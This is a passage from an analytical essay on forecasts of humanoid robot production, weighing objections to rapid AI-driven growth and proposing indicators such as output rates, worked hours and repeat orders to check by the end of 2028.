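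Davidson and MacAskill discuss output doubling every week. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks, so even a very large stock of raw materials would soon run short. They also discuss natural resources as a limit.

### Objections to the growth argument

Some critics say the economy would run out of inputs. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would slow growth little. He accepts that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years. But a single missing part can stop a production line however little it costs, and Tesla's difficulty with magnets comes from Chinese export limits.

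Others doubt that people would want so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before demand runs short. Demand for today's robots is a more immediate problem, because many of them go to laboratories and shows, which need only a limited number.

Brooks's objection about dexterity also applies to production. If Binder is right that simple grippers can do most of the work, makers could skip the hands that are delaying Optimus. Tesla has persisted with hands, which suggests it expects its customers to need them. A large market for robots with grippers would support Binder's view and let agents start work before anyone solved the problem of hands.

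Finally, some tasks may be hard to automate. If people must still do a share h of all tasks, and workers freed from other tasks can do them, output can rise by a factor of 1/h before it needs more workers. If people must do one task in 20, output can rise twentyfold, and Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. But if robots can do only a tenth of the tasks, h is 0.9 and output can rise by only 11%. Today's robots are much closer to the second case, which is why Binder's growth rates depend heavily on AGI.

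### From 50,000 to a million a year

World output in early 2026 was equivalent to about 45,000 humanoids a year, so 50,000 a year is a reasonable starting point for January 2027. Reaching a million a year would take a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings.

| Output doubles every | Yearly rate at the end of 2028 | Reaches 1 million a year | Reaches 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 800,000 | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |
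| Year | 200,000 | Spring 2031 | Summer 2034 |
| Two years | 100,000 | Summer 2035 | Spring 2042 |

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to the date. The industry's recent doubling time of about seven months would put it near the first row, but AGIBOT's output barely grew last summer. A company making a constant 20,000 robots a year would need 50 years to build a million.

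Tesla's plan is faster than any row in the table. If Tesla reached 20,000 robots a week in late 2027, it alone would be making a million a year, more than a year before the whole industry would reach that rate by doubling its output every six months. Musk's earlier forecast for Optimus and the unsolved problems with the robot's hands are good reasons to expect a later date.

Denain and Rivière's estimate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 requires the annual rate to double every eight to ten months, starting from 50,000 at the start of 2027. Their more optimistic range of 5 to 10 million requires a doubling every six to seven months. Both estimates depend on a breakthrough in 2027, while the companies' targets usually don't mention one.

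AGIBOT expects large-scale use of robots in factories in 2027, according to Dünya. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, expects commercial services to adopt robots sooner than factories or homes. Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots would be consistent with a steep rise in the mid-2030s if AGI came in 2030. If AGI came in 2050, the industry could grow slowly for decades first.

### What to watch for by the end of 2028

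Total robot output would help distinguish between the forecasts. A production rate of about 800,000 robots a year would fit a doubling every six months, while 100,000 to 200,000 would fit slow adoption much better. The count would have to exclude small personal robots, because a few companies like PrimeBOT could otherwise reach the higher figure by themselves.

Hours of useful work would be more informative than the number of robots. In October AGIBOT (2026) proposed a measure called Worken:

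Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency

The last term compares a robot's output with a benchmark, such as a person doing the same job. If 1,000 robots each work alone for 4,000 hours a year at 80% of a person's pace, the total is 3.2 million hours. Another 10,000 robots in storage would add nothing to it. AGIBOT would benefit from a generous benchmark, so buyers or an independent body would need to check the results. If shipments rose fivefold by 2028 while this total hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption would look right.

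Repeat orders would help test the same forecast of slow adoption. Schaeffler's first phase ends in June 2027. If the company then put hundreds of robots to work without discounts or parts contracts, that would be evidence against the forecast. The forecast would gain support if most customers still had ten robots or fewer at the end of 2028.

The Anthropic researchers' view depends most on how long it takes to teach a robot a new job. The view would gain support if general models cut that time from months to days on robots from several makers, without new training data for each task. Better robot programs alone wouldn't be enough if engineers still spent months on every production line.

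Brooks doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030. A robot hand that did varied paid work for a year without frequent repairs would be evidence against his forecast. If most working robots in 2028 had wheels and grippers, he would be right about hands, but agents could still have plenty of robots to command.

Binder's argument is harder to test by 2028 because it starts with AGI. Early support would come from robots taking over the assembly of other robots, including the work people now do fitting small parts into Optimus's hands. Slow growth in robot numbers wouldn't refute the argument if AI still couldn't do most remote jobs, but the argument would be wrong if an AI could do those jobs and still couldn't operate a robot.
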